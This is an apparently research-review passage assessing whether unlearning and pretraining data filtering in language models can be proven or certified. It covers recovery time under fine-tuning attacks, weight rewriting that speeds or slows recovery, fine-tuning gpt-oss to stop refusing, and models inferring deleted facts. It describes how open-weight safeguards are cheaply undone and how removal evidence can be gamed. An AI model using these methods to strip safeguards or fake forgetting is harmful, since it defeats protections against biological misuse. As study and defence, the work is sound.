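A detailed log is still useful. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A reviewer can repeat some of the steps and check that they lead from one saved set of weights to the next. If 1% of the recorded steps can't be reproduced, a reviewer who repeats 300 steps chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that fails.

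These checks catch careless or incomplete records but miss successful forgeries, because the forged steps also reproduce when re-run. The reviewer also has to allow for small differences between computers, which gives a forger some room for error. A successful re-run therefore shows only that the recorded history could have produced the weights. Repeating the whole run would take about as much computation as training the model.

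Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only which algorithm it ran, and they propose doing so with verifiable computation, a family of cryptographic methods for proving that a particular program produced a particular output from particular inputs. These methods could show that the released weights came from a specified dataset and training program, but Thudi and colleagues offered them as a promising direction, not a working system for large models. The reviewer would still have to establish that the dataset contained no virology and that nothing else in it taught the ability.

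Evidence that a developer computes for itself needs particular care. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers demonstrate deletion by comparing the original and unlearned models. Their statistic is the average drop in the log-probability of an answer's tokens, which should be large for deleted data and small for everything else. When an unlearning method does not produce a clear gap between the two, they train the model further to create one.

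The statistic then mainly shows that the developer trained the model to do well on it. In their full system, the *original* model also still drafts the answers, and a filter rejects drafts that the statistic would flag. This may be a reasonable way to stop a service from repeating someone's personal data, but it is worthless as evidence of removal because the weights that hold the knowledge are still in use.

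### Checking the test against a retrained model

Retraining without the data takes too much computation to do for every deletion request, but a developer can do it a few times to find out whether a less demanding test works. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned 1-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter language models on 1,000 records from each of two datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. The resulting models could not have learned those records from fine-tuning, so a sound test should pass these models.

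The test was a membership inference attack, which compares the deleted records with records not used in fine-tuning. People often take an AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than guessing, as a sign of successful forgetting. Both retrained models scored 0.47 on scientific abstracts. On books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the test would have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records.

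The problem seems to have been the comparison group, which came from a different population of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced it with unused books from the same source as the deleted ones, one model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They tried this only after seeing the failure and did not repeat it on the other model.

They then used the abstracts, where the test worked, to assess three approximate unlearning methods on the smaller model. To pass, a model had to score near 0.5, change mainly on the deleted records, and remain useful. None of the settings they tried passed. Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent gave an average score close to 0.5, but all four severely damaged the model. Even in the mildest case, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose almost thirteenfold on the records it was supposed to keep.

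A routine update that deleted nothing also changed the models' loss on the "deleted" abstracts, by 13% of the change that retraining produced. A developer who measured the combined effect of unlearning and a routine update could therefore attribute too much of it to unlearning.

Gulati and Wunder used small models, changed only a small set of added weights, and repeated each experiment three times. They do not claim that the methods would fail elsewhere. Their audit covers only records added in fine-tuning, where they controlled exactly what data each model was trained on, so it cannot establish what a model learned in pretraining. For a claim about virology learned in pretraining, the equivalent reference would be a twin pretrained on filtered data. A developer who can't afford a full-sized twin could train a small pair, one with the virology papers and one without, and check that the proposed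 test distinguishes them. That would show whether the test works at that size, but the developer would still have to argue that it works on the model it plans to release.

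## Cost of recovery as a standard of proof

Even if a developer proved that a model was never trained on virology, someone who downloaded the weights could still teach it the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. One response is to certify that restoring an ability to a stated level takes at least a certain amount of data, training or money, rather than that the model lacks the ability.

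A reviewer can measure the cost of recovering an ability, such as the cost of reaching 60% on an exam, without a reference model. Judging whether the ability is gone requires such a model, and often none exists. The cost of recovery also bears more directly on the risk of an open release, since an attacker doesn't care whether the ability was hidden in the weights or learned afresh.

### Defining recovery time

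Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time for one fully specified attack. The attack $\mathcal{A}$ fixes which weights the attacker trains, with what algorithm, and how large the updates are. If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ updates, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss on the attacker's data, and $\epsilon$ is the loss at which the ability counts as restored, the recovery time is

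$$\tau(\theta_0;\mathcal{A})=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}.$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training. If the attack never reaches the threshold, the recovery time is infinite. Experimenters often use an exam score as the threshold instead of a loss.

A certificate is a number $B$ that no attack in a stated class $\mathfrak{A}$ can beat:

$$B\le\min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau(\theta_0;\mathcal{A}).$$

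The bound has to hold for every training algorithm in the class because attackers choose their own methods. Suppose one algorithm restores the removed capability in 9,000 updates, another in 2,000 and another in 150. An attacker who knows about the fastest one needs only 150 updates, so the developer can't certify more than 150 against a class that includes it.

Certification requires a lower bound on recovery time, but experiments mostly provide upper bounds. An attack that succeeds after 150 updates shows that recovery takes at most 150, while one that fails after 10,000 shows only that this particular attack needs more. A certificate therefore needs an argument that also covers untried attacks.

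Limiting the attacker's resources turns recovery time into a test that a model can pass or fail, such as "no attacker in this class reaches 60% within 10,000 updates". The unit matters because an update on 1,000 documents takes far more computing than an update on one. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as competing measures, and this variety makes results hard to compare. Rosati and colleagues count only updates, and note that a claim about computing must also include any work the attacker does on the model before training.

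Whether a model appears to resist recovery can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates in fine-tuning. In February, several of the same researchers tested nine models that had undergone unlearning or a similar treatment (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*). They fine-tuned each model at five learning rates and counted the updates it took to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions. A model protected with TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, was still at 31% after 510 updates at the lowest rate, but passed 60% after about 66 updates at the two highest. A reviewer who had tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR worked.

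### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues ran longer fine-tuning attacks than any of the earlier studies they reviewed. They had filtered the training data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models using a blocklist of terms from 24,453 biology papers, flagging every document that contained at least two of its terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the text used in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage a classifier rechecked the flagged documents, and only 5% of that stage's text was removed.

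The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers, the kind that the WMDP biology questions came from. They went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens in total. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a model's activations on text about the forbidden subject.

The circuit-breaking models returned to the level of an unprotected model after a small part of this training. Their protection also failed when the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles with no particular focus on biology. The filtered models did not improve after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. They improved when trained on the biology papers but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model throughout. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning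 as the best methods applied after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues used a generous criterion for success. In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, they say they counted filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score stayed below the unfiltered model's, so a model that regained 90% of the difference would pass. They also write that they tested "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and don't expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data.

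The attack was also very cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated its cost from the reported computing time. Four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which puts one run that trains all the weights at close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They describe this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after such a run, so $50 bought only a partial recovery. Full recovery by the same method would cost more, but even ten times as much would be only $500.

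Other attacks may be faster. In their February experiments, Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned the strongly filtered model. It passed 60% after about 126 updates at the highest learning rate they tried, but was still at 48% after 510 updates at the next rate down. The nine unlearned models needed 20 to 66 updates at the highest rate, so the filtered model took roughly two to six times as many. The comparison is rough because the unlearned models all came from a different and more capable original. Still, "resists 10,000 steps" applies only to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and is not a lower bound on the model's recovery time.

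### Computing, data and skill

Computing is hardly a barrier at these prices. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 updates almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands more for very little extra money. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but a hundredfold increase would raise the price of this attack to only $5,000.

The need for data is a more promising barrier, and it distinguishes filtering from suppression. An attacker could restore the circuit-breaking models with Wikipedia articles, so the biology data cost nothing. To restore a filtered model, the attacker has to find the missing biology material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and cite the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP. The WMDP figure probably overstates what an attacker would pay, because it includes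 experts' time for writing and checking thousands of exam questions, while the attack itself used scientific papers. Where the missing material is freely available, the data barrier may be close to nothing. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that restoring filtered protein models took at most $47 to $79 of computing.

The data barrier should be higher for knowledge that few people have written down. Hazardous data would also take more expertise to assemble than the harmless substitute used in these experiments, though O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how that effort relates to the attack's success. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck at all. A developer who relies on this barrier should therefore estimate what it would take to obtain data on the specific subject.

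Skill is the least durable of the three barriers. Some attackers can't fine-tune a language model, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, but they can download a restored copy once someone else uploads one. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A claim about recovery cost should therefore be based on the most capable person who might publish the result, even if the typical attacker is a novice.

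### The same model with different weights

Rosati and colleagues show that proving the weights contain no information about virology does not prove that recovery must be slow, because different weights can produce exactly the same model. A developer therefore cannot use such a proof to avoid testing attacks one by one.

Take a model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. Setting both to 1 gives the same outputs as setting $a$ to 4 and $b$ to ¼, since the product is 1 either way. But the two versions learn at different speeds. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$. For small steps, the product therefore changes by about

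$$-\eta g\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The bracket is 2 for the first version and about 16 for the second, so the second learns eight times as fast. Large language models allow similar rewriting, in which someone enlarges some weights and shrinks others so that the effects cancel. If the rewritten weights are $A\theta$ for some invertible matrix $A$, ordinary gradient descent on them acts on the original weights as

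$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\mathsf T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The matrix product speeds up learning in some directions and slows it in others. This formula holds for plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms need their own analysis.

Rewriting the weights doesn't change any measure of information. Anyone can calculate either set of weights from the other, so both contain the same information about the deleted data. The outputs are identical, so they also contain the same information about the correct answers. A certificate based only on information must therefore guarantee the same minimum recovery time for every version, and that minimum can't exceed the shortest recovery time among them.

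This is a problem because removing all the information does not always make the fastest version slow. Rosati and colleagues show this with a small example. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the correct answer is $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The developer could have produced this release by training only on safe data that never changed $a$, in which case the weights also contain no information about the hazardous data. Yet the squared loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a=0$ is $-1$, so one update with a learning rate of 1 sets $a$ to 1 and makes the model perfect.

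The task in this example is to learn a simple rule from one data point, which is very different from learning a body of arbitrary facts. If neither the weights nor the fine-tuning data contain any information about a fact, training on that data can't produce it. Removing information can therefore force an attacker to find the facts somewhere else, but it can't guarantee that the model will learn them slowly. This fits the Deep Ignorance results, in which filtering made biology data necessary but the training still took little compute.

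### Training order

Rosati and colleagues also show that recovery time can vary when the information in the weights stays the same and nobody rewrites anything. Their model is a single weight that starts at zero. It trains on one hazardous example, whose label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and on $T-1$ safe examples whose label is zero. The hazardous example moves the weight to $\eta Y$, and every later safe example shrinks it by a factor of $1-\eta$. If $i$ examples come before the hazardous one, the final weight is

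$$\theta=\eta(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}\,Y.$$

The sign of the weight always reveals $Y$, so the weight holds the same information about $Y$ wherever the hazardous example appeared in training. But if the example appeared early, the weight ends up closer to zero, and the attacker starts further from the target. With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes 18 updates if the hazardous example came last and 19 if it came first. This one-update difference grows if the original training used a higher learning rate than the attack.

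The researchers saw a similar trend in a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on a fixed amount of material for a target task, either classifying news articles or generating short texts, and varied when this material appeared among other text. Recovery tended to be faster when the material appeared later. They didn't measure the information in these models, so the experiment shows only that training order affects recovery speed.

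### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the rewriting argument to the 6.9-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on about 1,170 of the WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. Each run made one pass through the questions, in 293 updates. They repeated each condition three times, with the questions in a different order each time.

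| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After a single rewriting pass over some of the weights, with no extra data, the filtered model's training accuracy matched the unfiltered model's. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artifact of how the weights happened to be written, and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

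That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers sped up recovery only for the filtered model. They tested the unfiltered model both as released and with recovery slowed down. By their own argument, the relevant recovery time is that of the fastest version, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. If rewriting also speeds up recovery for the unfiltered model, some of the gap could reappear.

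The match is also closer on the training questions than on the held-out ones, which are better evidence of biology knowledge. On the held-out questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. With only 100 questions, chance could easily produce a six-point difference, and repeating the training doesn't reduce this uncertainty much because every run used the same questions. The filtered model's improvement from 45.3% to 54.0% is uncertain for the same reason. Some of the held-out gains may also come from near-duplicate questions in WMDP or from test-taking tricks.

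All the runs used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, so it isn't clear how much an attacker with a better training algorithm would gain from rewriting. The attack they are meant to explain used papers instead of exam questions and lasted more than 30 times as long. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers suppressed some news categories in BERT-Tiny, a small language model, and rewriting cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25. The attacker could choose the best of three learning rates, but the original and rewritten models both did best at the highest, so the original might have recovered faster at an even higher rate. The researchers ran this comparison only once.

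The missing comparison matters much less, however, under an absolute standard. A developer who claims that restoring a filtered model takes many updates can't defend that claim by saying the unfiltered model might be faster still. The slowed-down unfiltered model had lost no knowledge and gave the same answers as before, yet it took 225 updates to reach a level that the filtered model reached in 150. Slow fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a developer has removed anything.

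### Methods that slow fine-tuning

Some developers might want to slow fine-tuning on purpose. In a February paper, Rosati and colleagues present SpecDef, a method that rewrites a model so that its outputs stay the same but its loss becomes extremely sensitive to some changes in the weights. Ordinary updates then overshoot and wreck the model, while updates small enough to be safe have almost no effect. In the main tests, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate tested when SpecDef was applied strongly enough. SpecDef also resisted three more sophisticated training algorithms.

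The same paper proves that an informed attacker can undo this kind of protection by rewriting the model again, into a larger one that gives the same outputs and trains at a normal speed. The extra size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which the developer distorted the weights, so raising that factor from a thousand to a million only doubles the extra size. Under the theorem's assumptions, which the researchers consider standard for modern networks, the result applies to every method that slows convergence by distorting the weights.

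Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which slowing fine-tuning can prevent accidents and casual misuse, from a "security regime", in which attackers are determined. A certificate for SpecDef could hold for users who run standard fine-tuning software but not for anyone who has read the paper, so it would have to state which users it covers. For open weights, a certificate that covers only users of standard software is hard to defend, because a single expert can share the repaired model.

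### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder by intervening earlier, while the model was still learning. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject, and they trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. In the main setup, they followed every 50 ordinary updates with one gradient ascent update on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary updates repaired most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

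They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted the training tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. For each model, the attacker used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering documents |
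|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage over filtering grew with model size. General performance fell only slightly, although the models became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi stress that even with a twentyfold increase, the absolute amounts are small. Two million tokens is about 200 research papers, or 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Every model reached the threshold within the attack budget. The researchers pretrained each model only once and don't claim that the trend extends to larger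 models or to hazardous subjects.

These amounts also show how much the training needed for recovery depends on the threshold. Filtering alone withstood only 0.1 million tokens here, compared with about 300 million in the Deep Ignorance experiments. Ten medical papers may teach a model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which is probably most of what it needs to predict them better, but they can't teach it much medicine. On medical questions, the two largest DETER models were still behind the filtered ones at the end of a longer attack. A developer who reported only the number of tokens needed to recover text prediction could therefore understate how long it takes to restore useful knowledge.

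Poor performance at release was also a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning recovery would take. Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways of combining the ordinary and suppressing updates. In one, both kinds of update shared the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and in the other, each had its own. In the 224-million-parameter model, sharing the averages damaged prediction of medical text about three times as much as keeping them separate. Yet the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the one with separate averages. Nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few updates of the attack.

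We don't know how much of DETER's advantage would remain after the rewriting that Rosati and colleagues describe. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery only under fine-tuning, so their results are upper bounds on recovery time for the attacks they ran. DETER still looks worth adding for a developer who is already filtering, but these results don't support a certificate.

### Comparing a model with what already exists

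Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker with a given budget could make the model, rather than how much an attacker would have to spend to make it dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, made the model as hazardous as they could, and compared the result with existing models.

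OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to stop refusing requests. This brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve it at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and training data that included expert material. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they also compared them with open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

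The biology version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and a point higher on the other. This mattered because OpenAI had classed o3 as below its "High" risk threshold. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with browsing. The cybersecurity version barely improved, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

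Worst-case fine-tuning also gave a more realistic picture than the training record would have. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. A reviewer might have taken this as evidence of lower ability, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

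The difference between the two standards is easiest to see with a function $C(b)$, the highest capability that an attacker with budget $b$ can get from a model. A cost standard fixes a dangerous level of capability and asks for the smallest budget that reaches it. OpenAI's relative standard fixes a large budget and asks how much the new model adds to the best alternative:

$$C_{\text{new}}(b)-\max_j C_j(b),$$

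where $j$ runs over the existing models. A model can fail a cost standard and pass this one. If a rival model already offers the same dangerous ability for $50, releasing another that costs $50 to restore adds little by this measure.

Wallace and colleagues could set only lower bounds on what an attacker could do with gpt-oss and with rival open models. They acknowledge that more varied data, better tools or further pretraining on the filtered documents might have made gpt-oss more capable, and they didn't fine-tune the rivals. Underestimating gpt-oss makes its release look safer than it is, while underestimating the rivals makes it look more dangerous. The researchers expect that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss, in which case the comparison overstates how much it added to what attackers could already do.

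A relative standard becomes more permissive as other models improve. Open models have advanced since August 2025, so a developer who repeated the comparison today could justify releasing a more capable model than gpt-oss. One careless release would also raise the baseline for every developer. If each release may exceed the best existing model by two points on an exam, ten releases can raise the best score by 20 points without any of them failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

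Cost claims can also become outdated, but they refer to a fixed level of capability, so a reviewer can repeat the test each year and see when the claim stops being true. A relative claim can remain true every year even as the models people can download become steadily more dangerous.

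## Whether removal of one ability covers related abilities

Measuring how hard it is to restore an ability tells a reviewer only about the ability tested, but the concern about an open release is wider. People want to know whether the model could help someone do harm with viruses. The developer usually answers with a score on some virology questions, arguing that a model that fails them lacks the wider ability.

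That conclusion also assumes that a model with the wider ability would have passed the exam. This is reasonable for an unedited model, because ordinary training teaches related facts together, so ignorance of some is good evidence of ignorance of the rest. But unlearning and filtering act on chosen material, and they can lower the exam score without removing abilities that used to accompany a high score.

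Unlearning lowered accuracy on WMDP's unreleased biology questions as well as on the public ones, which is some evidence that forgetting spreads to related abilities. However, the same project produced both sets of questions, so this was a fairly easy test.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone eight different unlearning methods, and found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP biology questions than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. To create the new questions, the researchers extracted 584 topics from the WMDP questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions from those articles.

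Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. That may be right, but the new questions are also easier to answer correctly without knowing the subject. Option C is correct 44% of the time, so a model that always chose it would beat the 25% expected by chance. In a check on some of the easier questions, non-specialists answered 48% correctly without help. The new questions also draw on encyclopedia facts, which appear in many more documents than the details of a specialist paper do. The gap probably overstates how much dangerous knowledge survived, but it shows that a low WMDP score can't replace a test of the surrounding subject.

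### An average can hide uneven effects

The best evidence on how unevenly removal can work comes from protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving nested sets of viral proteins out of the training data. The broadest exclusion covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, and the narrowest covered only viruses that infect humans. They compared these models with an unfiltered model of each size.

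On average, filtering worked as intended. It made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, with a larger effect in larger models, and changed loss on non-viral sequences by at most 0.008 nats. An equivalence test on 3,000 sequences placed that change within a margin of 0.02 nats.

The average for viruses conceals a lopsided result. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, a single viral family accounted for about 77.5% of the total drop in sequence prediction, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The researchers also tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, using the correlation with laboratory measurements:

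| Viral proteins | Laboratory datasets | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All families together | 31 | −0.124 |
| Most affected family | 6 | −0.342 |
| Next most affected family | 3 | −0.294 |
| A barely affected family | 9 | −0.018 |
| Another barely affected family | 5 | −0.010 |

Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop in performance only for the most affected family. The estimate for the next most affected family rests on three datasets, and its confidence interval includes zero. Across the 22 datasets outside those two families, the average drop is about 0.04, a third of the headline figure. Someone who read only the headline average would believe that filtering had weakened the model across virology, when it had made almost no difference for some viruses.

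A small drop in performance on a protein family has two possible explanations. The unfiltered model may never have predicted that family well, so filtering had little to remove. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this, since performance tended to drop more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well. Alternatively, the filtered model may have learned much of what it needed from other proteins. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and only the filtered model's score on each family can distinguish them.

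The result also shows a limit in the definition of removal. A model trained without viral proteins is itself the reference model, so the removal claim is true for every family. But for families where the filtered model does as well as the unfiltered one, filtering offers no protection, even though the removal claim is true.

Narrower filters provide a more direct test of whether related abilities are lost too. When the researchers excluded only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the loss in performance was largely confined to those families. This suggests that a developer can't rely on a narrow filter to have broad effects. Maiwald and colleagues still find the result encouraging, because if models don't readily generalise from one family to another, controlling access to data on a particular family could work.

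Permitted and excluded material were less separate in the mutation test, where training on data that the filter had always allowed restored part of an excluded ability. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter filtered model only on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on held-out viral datasets from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, or 33% on a separate set of viral datasets. The filter still had an effect, since the unfiltered model remained 0.091 ahead after the same training.

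Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences themselves fully restored sequence prediction for less than $80, even at 3 billion parameters. The cost varied between groups of viruses, so a single recovery cost can mislead just as a single average score can. The researchers trained each model only once and stress that their tests are proxies that don't measure anyone's ability to cause harm.

### Facts that follow from other facts

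After a developer removes a fact from a model, the model may still be able to deduce it from facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model can still state that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets both facts from the model can recover the removed one by applying the rule that a wife is the mother of her husband's children, which holds in this example but not in many real families.

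Wu and colleagues call it deep unlearning when this is no longer possible. Let $K$ be the facts that the model knew, $U$ the facts it lost, and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from one another. The deductive closure $\Omega$ is everything that follows from a set of facts by those rules, including the facts themselves. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R).$$

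In the example, the developer has to delete the target and at least one of the two supporting facts, which are the marriage and who Wyatt's father is. Since either supporting fact will do, there can be several smallest sufficient sets. If the model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the developer has to delete that fact too.

To test existing unlearning methods, the researchers taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules linking the relationships. They tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. They scored each attempt by recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the model lost, and by accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both, even though each attempt targeted a single fact. For some targets, a sufficient set contained more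 than ten facts.

Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard. If a smallest sufficient set has ten facts and the model loses only eight of them, the target still follows from the remaining facts, because otherwise those eight would have been a smaller sufficient set.

The largest of these models had only eight billion parameters, but newer and larger models show the same conflict. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from knowing that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched the model for chains of facts that support it. They then compared deleting the targets alone, with all the supporting facts they had found, and with a small selection of those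 facts.

They made the selection by finding a minimum cut. If $P_1, P_2, \dots$ are the chains supporting a target and $c(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the cut is the set $C$ that solves

$$\min_C \sum_{t\in C} c(t)\quad\text{such that } C\cap P_i \neq \varnothing \text{ for every } i.$$

It breaks each chain at one link or more while removing as little confident knowledge as possible. The table gives results for negative preference optimisation with a retain term. The forgetting score measures how much the supporting chains weakened. It is 0 if the model's confidence in them did not change and 1 if every chain broke, and it can be negative if confidence rose. The other columns give the share of nearby facts outside those chains for which the model's answer did not change.

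| Facts deleted | Forgetting, Qwen | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Deleting everything that supports the targets nearly guarantees forgetting and can severely damage the model. With plain gradient ascent, Gemma got a perfect forgetting score, but all of its answers about nearby facts changed and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero. The minimum cut was a good compromise on Qwen and a mediocre one on Gemma.

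The method also cannot cut chains that nobody has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as the researchers found using a reference map of the novels. The average forgetting score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, and a subject like virology contains far more than 200 facts. The score comes from multiple-choice questions with "Unknown" as an option, so a model that had learned to choose "Unknown" would score well even if it had lost no knowledge.

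Some evidence suggests that existing methods leave the connections between facts in place. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from models using three techniques that add no new knowledge. For five unlearning methods, answers that require combining several facts were often easier to recover than answers that require only one.

Derivation creates much the same difficulty for dangerous subjects as the protein models did. A twin model trained without any hazardous papers might also infer a hazardous fact from textbooks, in which case the edited model would have no more of the ability than the twin. The developer's claim of removal would be correct, but a user could still get the answer. The experiments on family relations don't show how often this happens, because those relations follow strict rules, whereas most inferences in biology are uncertain and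 need checking in a laboratory. A developer can find out by asking the model questions that require several steps of reasoning from permitted knowledge, not just recall.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Users can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed an open-book test this way. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write a question from each of 1,000 scientific paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

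Passing the test mainly shows that the models could read answers from the accompanying text. The test did not measure whether they could combine ten papers into a plan, which is much harder. Still, the result shows that we cannot conclude a model is unable to help with something just because it doesn't know about it. How much it can help depends on how easily users can find the right documents, or on whether the model can search for them itself.

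Suppression did better than removal when models were given the information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, they failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. A developer worried about search tools therefore has a reason to use both methods, even though circuit breaking removes nothing. The combination failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents, so a removal claim about an open-weight model has to account for both attacks at once.

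### Edits that affect other subjects

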